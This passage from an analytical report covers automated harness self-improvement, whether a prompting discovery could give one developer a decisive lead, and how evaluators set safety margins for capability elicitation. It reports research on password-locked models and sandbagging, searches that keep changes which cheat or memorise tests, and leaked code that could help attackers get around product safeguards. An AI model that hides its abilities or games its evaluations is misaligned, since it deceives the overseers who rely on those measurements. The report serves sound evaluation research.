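Multiplying every term by *r* gives the same series without its first term, so rS = S − g and S = g ÷ (1 − r). This holds when *r* is at least 0 and below 1. If *r* equals 1, every round adds the same amount and the total has no limit. If *r* is above 1, each round adds more than the one before.

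Percentage scores are a bad unit for this, since they have to level off near 100 whatever *r* is. Compute-equivalent gain has no such cap. If the first round is worth a doubling of training compute, the totals are:

| r | Total doublings | Equivalent increase in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 times |
| 0.8 | 5 | 32 times |
| 0.9 | 10 | about 1,000 times |
| 0.95 | 20 | about 1 million times |

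When *r* is close to 1, small differences in it matter a lot. If training compute grows fourfold a year, a loop that starts with one doubling would need an *r* of 0.95 to reach AI Impacts' threshold for a substantial discontinuity.

A loop that levels off could still produce a sudden jump, because the formula limits the size of the gain but not its speed. With *r* at 0.9, nearly 90% of the total gain arrives in the first 20 rounds, and Meta-Harness completes 20 rounds in a few hours.

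Nobody has measured *r* well. The ARC-AGI-3 study included only two revisions, which are too few to estimate it. Scores on the search tasks overstate it, because each round can keep a lucky result or a trick that works only on those tasks. Updates can also make a system worse. Lehmann and Vahdati cite a study called SEAGym, in which a system completed 39 of 40 planned updates while its success rate on test tasks fell by 14.5 points.

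### What could keep the loop going

One way to keep *r* high is to improve the agent that makes the changes. In a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine where the original agent made all the changes, scores rose early, but the gains quickly tapered off. The full system kept improving for longer, presumably because agents that were better at programming were also better at modifying their own code.

Keeping old versions also helps. The ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent include two that scored worse than their parents, and a loop that kept only the current best would have discarded them. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which goes further and guides its search by how well all of an agent's descendants perform.

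Stricter acceptance rules protect earlier gains. *Self-Harness* (2026) has a model edit its own harness but accepts an edit only after checking that it hasn't broken anything. In *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) describe an experiment in which unrestricted search got the highest score on its own development tasks but brought almost no gain on other benchmarks and more than doubled the tokens used per task. They also warn that a search will keep any change that raises the score, including cheating. Some searches have produced programs that memorise the visible tests.

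Evidence conflicts on whether a better improver makes better proposals. Shah and Kathrotia cite experiments in which mid-sized models, once past a basic level of competence, proposed harness updates about as useful as those from the best models. If that is generally true, improving the improver can't keep *r* high for long. In ReCreate, however, Claude Opus 4.5 was a far better optimiser than GPT-5-mini. The experiments that showed little difference mostly concerned prompts and written skills, and redesigning an agent's tools may require a more capable model.

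### Why a frozen model sets a ceiling

A harness can contain any program, so in principle there is no limit to what a model and a harness can do together. For example, a weak model attached to a chess engine plays excellent chess. But a model that improves its own harness has to write the program itself and then use it well, which limits how much it can improve.

Lehmann and Vahdati found that a model can be limited by how well it plays or by how well it builds harnesses. Harnesses built by GPT-5.6 Sol did not help two other models, Terra and Luna, apparently because they couldn't play well enough to benefit. Sol did badly in harnesses built by Claude Sonnet, so Sonnet's weakness was at least partly in building harnesses.

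Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, asked whether automated search lets a model solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve. They used Meta-Harness and pass@k, the many-attempts test that Yue and colleagues had applied to reinforcement learning.

On LawBench, a test of predicting criminal charges from case descriptions, the new harness raised the single-attempt score of a model with 20 billion weights by 25 points. About 21 of those points came from cases the model had solved at least once in 64 attempts with the old harness. With the new harness, the small model beat one with 120 billion weights by 16 points on a single attempt, but the larger model led by 4 points when each had 64 attempts.

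The limit was clearest on the hardest questions in HotpotQA, a benchmark that requires combining facts from several articles. With 128 attempts, Qwen3-8B solved 70.7% of the hard questions in the original harness and 70.7% to 73.2% in the new harnesses found by the search. The larger Qwen3-32B solved 78.0% in the original harness. In one search, Qwen3-8B solved fewer of these questions than Qwen3-32B with each of the 40 candidate harnesses, regardless of the number of attempts. A new search with more emphasis on hard questions helped Qwen3-8B succeed on more of its attempts but didn't increase the number of questions it solved.

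A new harness can raise the ceiling somewhat by bringing in information that the model lacked. One question was about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The original harness repeated the question as its second search and never found the right article in 128 attempts. The new one searched for the name it had just found, and the model answered correctly 122 times. On AppWorld, where an agent operates simulated apps, new harnesses raised the share of hard tasks solved within 128 attempts from 82.5% to between 88.9% and 92.1%. Raising only the model's reasoning effort in the old harness also gave 92.1%. These results come from a few searches for better harnesses with mid-sized models, so they don't show how high the ceiling is for the strongest models.

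### Improving the harness and training a better model

AI systems can also speed up AI progress by helping to train the next model, for example by writing training code, running experiments or producing training data. This is easy to confuse with harness search because people call both self-improvement. Harness search is faster than training, needs far less computing power, and can be tried by anyone with access to a model, but it leaves the model's weights unchanged. Training changes the model that proposes harness changes and solves the tasks, so it can raise the limit on what the system can do.

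Zhang, Hu and colleagues say their system is inherently limited by the model it runs on, and they suggest letting a later version rewrite its own training script. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) already combines training with harness editing on a small scale, by training an 8-billion-weight model both to solve tasks and to edit its harness. On text classification, the model does about as well as Meta-Harness without a stronger model to propose the changes.

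Better harnesses can also help with model development by making models more useful for AI research, and a new model can let another round of harness search reach higher scores. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agent gained about 40 points when it ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 30 on the model it had evolved with. If harness search levels off on every fixed model, long-run progress still depends on how quickly better models arrive, and we can't learn from experiments with frozen weights whether AI will speed up their arrival.

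## Whether a prompting discovery could give one developer a decisive lead

If today's models have a large undiscovered capability, it matters who finds it. An older worry about advanced AI is that one project will discover a key insight and suddenly get far enough ahead of everyone else to dictate to the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such a lead a *decisive strategic advantage*, which Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, summarises as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination.

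In past technology races, the leader was usually a few months to a few years ahead. Bostrom worries that if AI systems began to improve very quickly, even a short lead could be decisive, because the leader might finish before the runner-up got far.

### One missing idea

Bostrom (2016), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, thinks a small group is more likely to make a critical breakthrough than to control most of the world's computing power. In his simple model of the race, a small team has a 10% chance of finding any particular idea in a year, and a team ten times larger has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If the project needs five ideas and each team has to find them all itself, the small team succeeds 0.001% of the time and the large one about 12%. If four of the five are already public, the chances rise to 10% and 65%, so sharing ideas multiplies the small team's chances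 by far more than the large team's.

A hidden capability in a public model would be an extreme case, because the developer has already paid for the training, anyone can rent or download the model, and the missing idea might be a single sentence. An outsider could well find it first. But the finder would gain a decisive advantage only if the capability were enormously valuable and they could keep it from everyone else.

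### Why a good prompt is hard to keep secret

In a reply to Bostrom that Grace includes in her summary, Paul Christiano argues that new technologies usually spread through the whole world, or at least to a handful of competing factions in wartime. Inventors normally sell or lease their technology because it is worth more when more people use it.

Prompts should spread even more easily than most technologies:

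- They are short. "Let's think step by step" is five words, which an employee who changes jobs can hardly forget.
- Rivals can check a rumour cheaply. At GPT-4's 2023 prices, 1,000 answers of 500 tokens each cost about $30.
- Customers can often see the effect, because the prompt changes what the model writes.
- Researchers want to publish. Bostrom points out that they prefer employers who let them present their work, partly because it builds their reputations.

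If all this holds, everyone with a similar model soon gets a similar gain, and the discovery doesn't change which developer leads.

However, a prompting method can widen an existing lead even when it is completely public, because not everyone has a similar model. Prompting PaLM to write out its reasoning greatly raised the largest version's maths score but not the smallest one's. Anyone could read about the method, but it most helped people with access to the biggest models.

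Customers also can't see a prompt that a company uses only in its own research. A developer that found a way to get much better experiments from its model might have good reason to keep that method out of its products.

### How quickly chain of thought and o1 spread

Within about two months of Google's chain-of-thought paper in January 2022, researchers had added majority voting to the method and built STaR's training loop on it. Some of them also worked at Google, so these early dates are weak evidence of how quickly rivals adopted the method. But by the end of the year, a team based mainly at Carnegie Mellon University was using chain of thought with an OpenAI model as the baseline for its own method, PAL. Chain-of-thought prompting became common practice in less than a year, at least in research.

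The method's spread looks slower if we count from July 2020, when GPT-3 users were already describing it online. Because publishing a method doesn't guarantee that anyone pays attention, a company that had noticed those posts could have had it almost to itself for the next 18 months.

OpenAI tried harder to protect o1, which it announced in September 2024. It didn't publish the training algorithm, and it hid the model's raw reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason. Rivals could have trained their own models on that reasoning. Even so, four months later DeepSeek released an open-weight reasoning model and described its method. DeepSeek's R1-Zero model slightly beat o1's announced score on the AIME maths exam.

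One exam isn't enough to show that the models were equally good overall. OpenAI must also have had the method for some time before September, and it had announced a stronger successor, o3, before DeepSeek published. OpenAI's lead was therefore longer than four months. But DeepSeek still worked out something similar, even though OpenAI had hidden both the algorithm and the reasoning.

### The Claude Code leak

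A scaffold is much longer than a prompt, but if it runs on customers' computers, the developer has to send them the code. Anthropic distributes Claude Code through npm, a public registry of software packages. Companies that want to keep such code private usually scramble it first. In version 2.1.88, Anthropic accidentally included a file that can be used to recover the original code from the scrambled version.

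Chaofan Shou, an intern at a blockchain company, announced the leak of Claude Code's source code at 4:23 am New York time on 31 March 2026, according to VentureBeat's *Claude Code's source code appears to have leaked* (2026). Within hours, people had saved the complete code in several public repositories, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026) reports. Anthropic removed the package promptly, but *Inside Claude Code* says users had already made more than 40,000 copies of the code.

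Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*, puts the leak at around 500,000 lines of code. It didn't include the model's weights, but competitors could study how the harness works and improve their own. Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the release. An early version of Claude Code had exposed its source in a similar way in February 2025, little more than a year earlier.

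Neither Liu and Han nor METR found that Claude Code clearly outperformed much simpler scaffolds, so a rival could already build a harness that did about as well on the tasks tested. VentureBeat's description of the leak as a "strategic hemorrhage of intellectual property" therefore looks exaggerated as far as coding ability goes. The leaked code may have been more useful for features that coding benchmarks don't measure.

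Gundlach and colleagues argue that the damage from such a leak depends on how closely the scaffold fits its model. If the scaffold works well only with that model, a thief needs the model's weights as well as the code. A scaffold that works with any model can improve many models after a single leak. They suggest making the scaffold depend on tools that run only on the developer's servers, so that stolen code is of little use by itself.

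### How one developer might stay ahead

Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that a project can build a large lead without ever innovating faster than the rest of the world, as long as it keeps its own discoveries secret while using everyone else's.

Suppose most projects publish everything and together produce 90 innovations a year. Project A makes 10 a year and project B makes 8, and both keep theirs secret. After three years, the public has 270 innovations, B has 294 and A has 300. A made only 30 of its 300 itself, but it has access to more than anyone else, and its lead over B grows by two every year.

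Secrets get out through leaks and spies, or because a company sells a product that others can copy. Kokotajlo doubts that leaking, spying and copying will speed up as much as research does, since companies will still employ people and use much the same computer networks. If rivals still need four months to copy a discovery when research is ten times faster, a four-month lead will equal 40 months of progress at the old rate. Assuming that the future resembles an Industrial Revolution running 10 to 100 times faster, he puts the chance that one project could gain a decisive advantage at 30% or more. He isn't very confident in this figure, which rests on historical analogies.

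The analogies fit some discoveries better than others. Someone who learns a secret prompt can use it the same day, but a bomb takes factories and materials as well as knowledge. That is partly why the Soviet Union, which had spies inside the Manhattan Project, built its first bomb four years after the United States did.

Gundlach and colleagues think scaffolds will probably concentrate the AI industry, though they admit they can't show this with their data. They expect good scaffolds to become expensive to design, as companies spend more computation searching for them, and to help costly models more than cheap ones. They also think a large developer could benefit from adjusting its model and scaffold together. Anthropic, for example, can train Claude inside Claude Code and then change Claude Code to suit the new Claude. An outside company can copy Claude Code but can't retrain Claude to fit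 its own scaffold, which might work worse with the next Claude.

Scaffolding could also narrow the gap between developers. If good scaffolds are cheap to make and help weak models most, small companies could use them to compete with developers of expensive models.

Evidence that joint tuning gives an advantage is currently mixed. On ordinary coding tasks, the big companies' own harnesses have mostly done no better than independent ones. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra did far better with the memory features that OpenAI designed for it. OpenAI offers those features to every customer, so they don't give it an advantage over its own users. But rivals would find the result harder to match, because after copying the features they would still have to train a model that uses them well.

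### What Anthropic kept out of METR's report

In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* gave outsiders an unusual view of how much one developer keeps secret. Anthropic let METR examine internal data to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

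A British parliamentary committee later asked about the redactions. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the full report for the same reason, and accepted that this makes METR's work harder for others to verify. According to the letter, METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR also estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that most of the speed-up came from using AI in research.

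If Anthropic kept up that pace for a year while a rival continued at the old rate, it would gain an extra year's worth of progress. But the rival has probably sped up too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says the findings match what both OpenAI and Anthropic had been saying. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

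The redactions are evidence that Anthropic thinks it knows things its competitors could use, but weaker evidence that any of these things is a prompt. The internal data that Mowshowitz lists is mostly about training, including pretraining, reinforcement learning and how much compute went to each area. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of what might slow its research down. Some of the missing text could describe better ways to organise AI agents, but training methods seem more likely given the list.

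Training methods are also easier to protect, because a rival who learns the idea still needs the means to use it:

| Discovery | What a rival needs to copy it | How it usually gets out | Past case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The words and a similar model | Papers, forums and the model's visible output | Chain of thought became common in research within a year of its paper |
| Scaffold | The code, or a good description, and a model that suits it | Papers, leaks and software on customers' computers | Claude Code's source spread within hours |
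| Training method | The idea, plus compute, data and skilled staff | Papers, staff who change jobs and independent discovery | DeepSeek passed o1's announced AIME score within four months |

### How large the jump would have to be

Even a perfectly kept secret gives a decisive advantage only if it is valuable enough. In the reply that Grace published in 2014, Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. A reader objected that a group might need to overpower only the world's militaries. Christiano answered that even a 1,000-fold increase would leave the team smaller than those militaries.

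Budgets have grown since then, and by the same calculation, a company that spends $100 billion would need only a 100-fold increase. The largest cost saving Gundlach and colleagues found between scaffolds was also 100-fold, but it was an extreme case on particular benchmarks. The gains in Davidson and colleagues' survey were likewise limited to particular tasks. Neither result is close to a 100-fold increase in everything a company does.

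Christiano thought a sudden change in which resources matter was a more realistic route. A company with 0.01% of the world's resources at today's prices might have 90% after a drastic revaluation. A prompt that turned an existing model into an excellent AI researcher could cause such a revaluation, since the companies with the most computing power could then run the most researchers. Christiano considered such an abrupt change unlikely. If a prompt caused one, whoever found the prompt would still have to keep it secret from other companies with large data centres and similar models.

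### When everyone gets the gain at once

The rapid spread of a prompting discovery makes one developer less likely to gain a decisive lead, but it also gives the new capability to people who want to do harm. If someone posts a much better scaffold for an open-weight model, everyone who has downloaded the model can use it that day, without further training.

Bostrom worries that some future technology may favour attackers, for instance if engineering a destructive microorganism becomes cheap while protecting against it remains very expensive. The more independent groups have such a technology, the more likely it is that one of them will use it. Suppose each holder has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. If they act independently, the yearly risk is about 0.1% with 10 holders and 63% with 10,000. Real holders differ a great deal, and most would never try to cause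 a catastrophe, but the number of holders still matters.

Defenders get the same scaffold, which helps if they can use it to fix software before attackers break in. The Claude Code leak also exposed some of the product's safeguards, because they are part of the harness. A security researcher told Nolan that details in the leaked code could help sophisticated attackers get around those safeguards.

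Quick copying also leaves the leading developer less time to be careful. Bostrom gives the example of an AI system that needs six more months of safety work after it is otherwise ready. A developer with a two-year lead can finish that work and stay ahead, but one whose rivals are four months behind will lose its lead if it waits.

Secrecy would reduce some of these risks, but the simplest discoveries are the hardest to keep secret because several people may make them independently, as happened with chain of thought. If a short prompt or a small scaffold can make an open-weight model dangerous, the developer's best chance to address the danger is before it releases the weights.

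## What benchmark scores and scaling curves miss

A developer about to publish a model's weights knows the model's scores on the developer's own tests, but also needs to know how much higher other people could push them. A score is nearly a lower bound on what the model can do, as evaluators often describe it, but this depends on what exactly is being bounded, and it can fail in several ways.

### When a score is a lower bound

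Take a fixed model, a task and a budget *b*. The model's capability at that budget is its best expected score over all the set-ups it could run in:

C(*b*) = the highest expected score of any set-up that costs no more than *b*

The expected score is the average over endless reruns on fresh questions of the same kind, so one lucky run doesn't count. The budget covers the computation for each answer and, if the concern is what outsiders might do, the work of building the set-up. An evaluation protocol within the budget is one of these set-ups, so its expected score may fall below the maximum but can't exceed it.

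With one attempt per GSM8K question, Codex did best when it wrote programs, so its capability at that budget was at least about 72%. With 40 attempts, it was at least about 80%. The definition doesn't determine how far above these figures the true maximum lies.

The definition also needs a rule about which set-ups count. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) counts only "reasonable" prompts, which don't themselves supply the capability. If the capability is translating French words, a prompt that includes a French–English dictionary doesn't count. This rule is good for judging the model but too strict for judging what people could do with it, because someone who wants to misuse the model can paste in the dictionary.

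Leaked test data can raise a score above the model's real capability, because the model may recall answers it couldn't work out. But discarding every suspiciously high score would hide real ability. METR, in its 2024 guidelines on elicitation, asks evaluators to find specific evidence of memorisation before discarding such a score. One sign is a working solution on the first attempt at a task that normally takes rounds of debugging.

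Luck can also inflate estimates of what AI agents can do. In late 2025, METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes on software tasks. To check that its tests could register higher scores, METR also calculated the time horizon of an imaginary agent that matched the best real agent on each task, and got about 10 hours. METR warns that this figure is far too high as an estimate of what anyone could build, because it picks the luckiest agent on each task after seeing the results.

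A high score can also come from human insight built into the scaffold. ARC Prize's harness scored 100% by replaying moves recorded from human players. That score was correct for the whole system, but it did not establish any minimum level of ability for the model by itself.

Even when a benchmark score is a sound lower bound on a model's ability, it applies only to the kind of task tested. METR reports that agents able to complete many hour-long coding tasks have made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. A score can therefore overstate how useful a model would be in an ordinary job, even if it understates what the model could do on the test.

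### How a technique changes a scaling curve

Scores can't go below 0% or above 100%, so researchers often fit an S-shaped curve to them. Converting each score *p* to its log-odds, ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), turns this curve into a straight line. A score of 50% becomes 0, and scores of 5% and 95% become about −2.9 and +2.9.

A new technique can raise this line by the same amount everywhere, or make it steeper. Suppose that without the technique the log-odds are −3 + *x*, where *x* goes up by one with each tenfold increase in training compute. One technique changes this to −2 + *x*, and another to −3 + 1.5*x*:

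| Training compute | No technique | Raised line (−2 + *x*) | Steeper line (−3 + 1.5*x*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 12% | 5% |
| 100 | 27% | 50% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 73% | 88% | 95% |

The technique that raises the line improves every model as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would. The technique that makes the line steeper doesn't improve the smallest model at all, but it improves the middle one as much as a tenfold increase would and the largest as much as a hundredfold increase would. Someone who tested it only on the smallest model would conclude that it doesn't work.

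Written reasoning mostly made the scaling line steeper. From the smallest to the largest PaLM model, the log-odds of a correct answer on GSM8K rose by about 0.8 for each tenfold increase in parameters when the model answered directly, and by about 1.9 when it wrote out its reasoning first.

A straight line through the direct-answer scores of the two smaller PaLM models predicts 18.6% for the largest, very close to its actual 17.9%. A line through their scores with written reasoning predicts 83%, far above the actual 56.9%. Two models are too few to estimate a steep slope reliably, and most model families come in only a few sizes.

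Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, got around this by combining 77 open models from 21 families. They measured scale mainly by three numbers summarizing each model's results on standard benchmarks, rather than by training compute, because families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into ability. The three numbers captured about 97% of the variation between models. The researchers fitted S-shaped curves from these numbers to GSM8K scores under three protocols: answering directly, reasoning first, and voting over five chains of thought. They left GSM8K out of the inputs to keep the prediction from being trivial.

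Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to the 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2, then tested them on the 30 larger models. The curves predicted scores accurately under all three protocols. Predictions from training compute or model size were less reliable. The gain from reasoning grew much faster with scale than the extra gain from voting. It also grew more in models with better general knowledge and programming skills, while better common sense made little difference. Twelve well-chosen models gave nearly the same curves as all 47.

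The researchers applied the method to agents too, and predicted GPT-4's results on two collections of agent tasks from much weaker models.

These results count against the idea that chain of thought suddenly starts to work at some model size. Evaluators could also save compute by trying each new prompt on a dozen small models to estimate how much it will help the largest one. Ruan and colleagues show that the size of a gain is predictable once people know the technique, but their method can't be used to predict a technique that nobody has tried.

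*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the upper edge of the scores that models reach after post-training, and how stable that edge is over time. The upper edge is more useful than an average for a safety decision, but both reflect only the methods that developers had already used.

### Abilities that researchers hid on purpose

Evaluators rarely find out how much their elicitation missed, because nobody knows the best an ordinary model can do. Greenblatt and colleagues solved this by hiding an ability themselves. For programming, they fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights to write good code when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate the bad code of a much weaker model with 1 billion weights. They then tried to recover the good code without the password by fine-tuning the model further, and compared the resulting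 score with the model's score when given the password.

On tasks with long answers, such as programs and worked maths solutions, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 examples weren't much better than four. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, probably because a one-letter answer contains much less information. Examples from one area of maths unlocked the others. Unlocking one subject often unlocked another, even when the researchers had used a different password for each.

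The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When the examples came from a weaker, error-prone model, the locked model did better than that model but stayed below its own hidden level, however many examples it was given. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous skills by fine-tuning it on examples from an earlier Claude, so those tests may have understated what Claude 3 could do.

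Evaluators who have no good examples but can recognise a good answer can use reinforcement learning. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming but did worse on maths, where the locked model was imitating a model so weak that there was hardly ever a correct solution to reinforce.

An evaluator who can fine-tune a model on expert examples can get a much tighter lower bound on its capability than one who can only write prompts. If fine-tuning doesn't raise the score, that is fairly good evidence that no ordinary prompt would have raised it much. The method is weakest for skills beyond those of human experts, since nobody can write the examples.

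The hidden abilities in these experiments may also have been unusually easy to find, because the researchers had recently trained them into the model and hidden them with a simple rule. In a small test, models trained with the lock from the start needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models that got the lock later. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) adds that abilities may be harder to elicit from a model that underperforms because of its own goals than from one locked with a password. The experiments also cover only abilities that some prompt could bring out, so they don't show what a model could do with new tools or a better scaffold, the source of many later gains on fixed models.

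### Old models and weak elicitation in published research

Most people learn what AI can do from published tests, and many of those tests used models that were already out of date. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured how far behind the models were. They searched for papers that tested language models in medicine, law, programming, education and other fields. For 12,668 of these papers, they could compare the best model tested with the best model available at the time of testing, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks and sets GPT-5 at 150.

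The median gap was 10.45 points. Models one major generation apart differ by about 12 points on this scale, so the typical paper tested a model almost a generation behind. The gap widened by about 4 points a year.

Gringras and Salahshoor call the wider problem a "publication elicitation gap", but the 10.45 points come entirely from the choice of model, not from elicitation. Some researchers tested an old model, and others tested a cheaper version when its developer already offered a better one.

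The figure is also uncertain. Most papers don't give the date of their tests, so the study assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. Assuming no delay gives a median gap of 14.84 points, and assuming a year gives 3.83. In the 746 papers that stated a date, the median was 3.52. Those papers may not be typical, but we can be much more confident about the direction of the result than about its size.

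The study records only what researchers disclosed about elicitation. Among papers with readable full text, 21.2% of those that tested a model with a reasoning mode stated whether the mode was on, and 5.6% of those that tested a model able to use tools stated whether it had any. A paper that leaves this out may still have used good settings, so we can't use these percentages to calculate how many benchmark points were lost to poor ones.

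The same study includes an example meant to quantify this. It starts from Claude Opus 4.6's 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified and lowers the score to 9.9% in nine steps, each to a weaker setting. Only three of the steps are based on direct comparisons, and each of those comparisons also switched to an older model. The example shows how losses multiply, but not how much of the 71-point drop is due to poor elicitation.

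Gringras and Salahshoor tested whether papers that found AI lacking had used weaker models than papers that praised it, and saw no clear difference. Conclusions about "AI" in general became more common. The two researchers estimate that about half of the abstracts drew one, although each paper had tested only particular models with particular settings.

### How evaluators allow for later gains

An evaluator who expects others to beat the measured score can add a safety margin. If the threshold for extra safeguards is 50% and later methods might add 20 points, the safeguards should start at a measured score of 30%.

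METR's guidelines try to get part of the way there by sorting an agent's failures. Suppose an agent completes 60 of 100 tasks:

- Ten of the failures are refusals or software crashes, which are usually easy to fix. The evaluators fix the problem and rerun the task, or simply count it as a success.
- Another five come from habits that help on some tasks and hurt on others, such as checking every step so carefully that the agent runs out of tokens. The evaluators can count these as fixable, or try to fix them on a separate set of practice tasks and accept whatever failures remain in the test.
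- The other 25 are errors with no obvious remedy, such as misunderstanding a technical idea. The evaluators try to reduce these on the practice tasks but don't correct them in the test.

If the evaluators count the refusals and crashes as successes, the agent's score becomes 70%, or 75% if they also count the failures caused by bad habits. The adjusted score is probably a better estimate of what other people could achieve, but it is no longer a strict lower bound, because an agent that refused a task might have failed it anyway.

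The evaluators then declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically, and that their margin is large enough. METR suggests checking these claims later by asking another team to beat the score and by comparing the forecast with what agents achieve. It also suggests trying the whole procedure on a password-locked model, which would show how much of a known hidden ability the evaluators can find. METR described the guidelines as informed guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation with them.

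METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows a margin in use. METR checked whether its estimate of the model's time horizon was too low, then projected the highest time horizon that OpenAI's models might plausibly reach in the next six months:

| Estimate | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| Main result | 2 hours 42 minutes |
| Without seven faulty tasks | 3 hours 28 minutes |
| Counting cheating as success | 3 hours 50 minutes |
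| In OpenAI's Codex scaffold, on slightly different tasks | Under 1 hour |
| Worst case for OpenAI's models by April 2026 | 13 hours 25 minutes |

More computation wouldn't have changed much either, since the model gained little beyond 5 million tokens per attempt. METR judged that even a time horizon of 20 hours would be too short for AI systems to speed up AI research more than tenfold or to survive on their own outside human control, the two dangers it was considering.

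The worst-case estimate is about five times the main result, while none of the checks on the model itself raised the estimate by more than 42%. Most of the margin therefore allows for better models, and only a little of it for better use of this one. The margin also depends on information from OpenAI, which told METR that it had shared any elicitation methods known to improve performance drastically, though METR didn't verify this.

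*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* claims that much of the practical progress in 2025 came from Claude Code and Codex. It also complains that METR doesn't test them, but METR had tried both and found no clear gain.

### Did the margin hold?

An Anthropic model came close to METR's worst case of about 13 hours a month before the projection's end date. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported in March that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours. The 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the true time horizon could have been well above 13 hours. This doesn't refute the projection, which covered only OpenAI's models, but METR had expected progress to exceed its worst case only 2.5% of the time. Cotra, who works at METR, had forecast in January that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of 2026, and by March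 thought this much too low.

A projection from past progress fails if progress speeds up. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear acceleration on several measures around when reasoning models appeared in 2024, though possibly less on tasks where answers are hard to check. A margin based on the years before 2024 would have been too small. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR compared the model with two trends from its earlier work. Over six months, time horizons grow by about 80% at the long-run doubling time of seven months and nearly triple at the more recent doubling time of four months. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

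The trend itself seems fairly secure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the estimates of how long each task takes people, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. Individual time horizons were much less certain. A consistent error in the human times could make a horizon 2.3 times too high or too low, which would use up almost half of a fivefold margin.

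A fivefold margin also represents a larger improvement in ability at some time horizons than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. For a model with a three-minute time horizon, a modest improvement could use up the whole margin.

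### Can past gains justify a margin?

The most direct way to set a margin for a fixed model is to look at how much earlier models gained after release. Suppose researchers had followed nine models for three years each and recorded how far each one's best known score rose. If the next model is like those nine, it has a 1 in 10 chance of gaining more than any of them did. After *n* models the chance is 1 ÷ (*n* + 1), so reducing the risk to 1 in 100 would require records for 99 models.

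No such collection exists. GPT-4 is one of the few models that people spent a year or more building scaffolds for, and its gains ranged from 8 points on METR's tasks to about 20 on WebArena. The largest gains are much bigger, such as GPT-5.6 Sol's rise from 13.3% to 95.4% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games when run in specially built software. A margin of 82 points would cover that rise, but it would trigger the safeguards for every model, even one that scored zero, which would make the test pointless.

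The published gains are also a biased sample. Some are too large because the first set-up was poor or the best prompt was lucky, while others are too small because people moved to a newer model before they had found the best the old one could do. We don't know which bias is larger, and there may be little public record for dangerous skills. Adding up the gains from separate techniques would overstate the total, since techniques such as prompted and trained reasoning overlap.

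Past gains are therefore a reasonable minimum for a margin. If competent teams have repeatedly added 10 or 20 points to similar models on similar tasks, a developer with a margin of 5 points needs a good explanation. But past gains can't show that a margin will almost certainly be enough.

A developer can get better evidence about its own model by paying a second team to beat the first team's score, as METR proposed. If the second team works for two months and adds 1 point, the teams have probably found the easy gains. If it adds 15, there are probably more to find, and the developer should widen the margin and try again. This wouldn't reveal gains from an idea that neither team has thought of, but it tests the developer's own model on the task it is concerned about.

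How long the margin has to last matters as much as its size. METR's projection covered six months, after which METR could test again. A margin for published weights has to last as long as copies remain in use, but the record of prompting gains goes back only to 2020.
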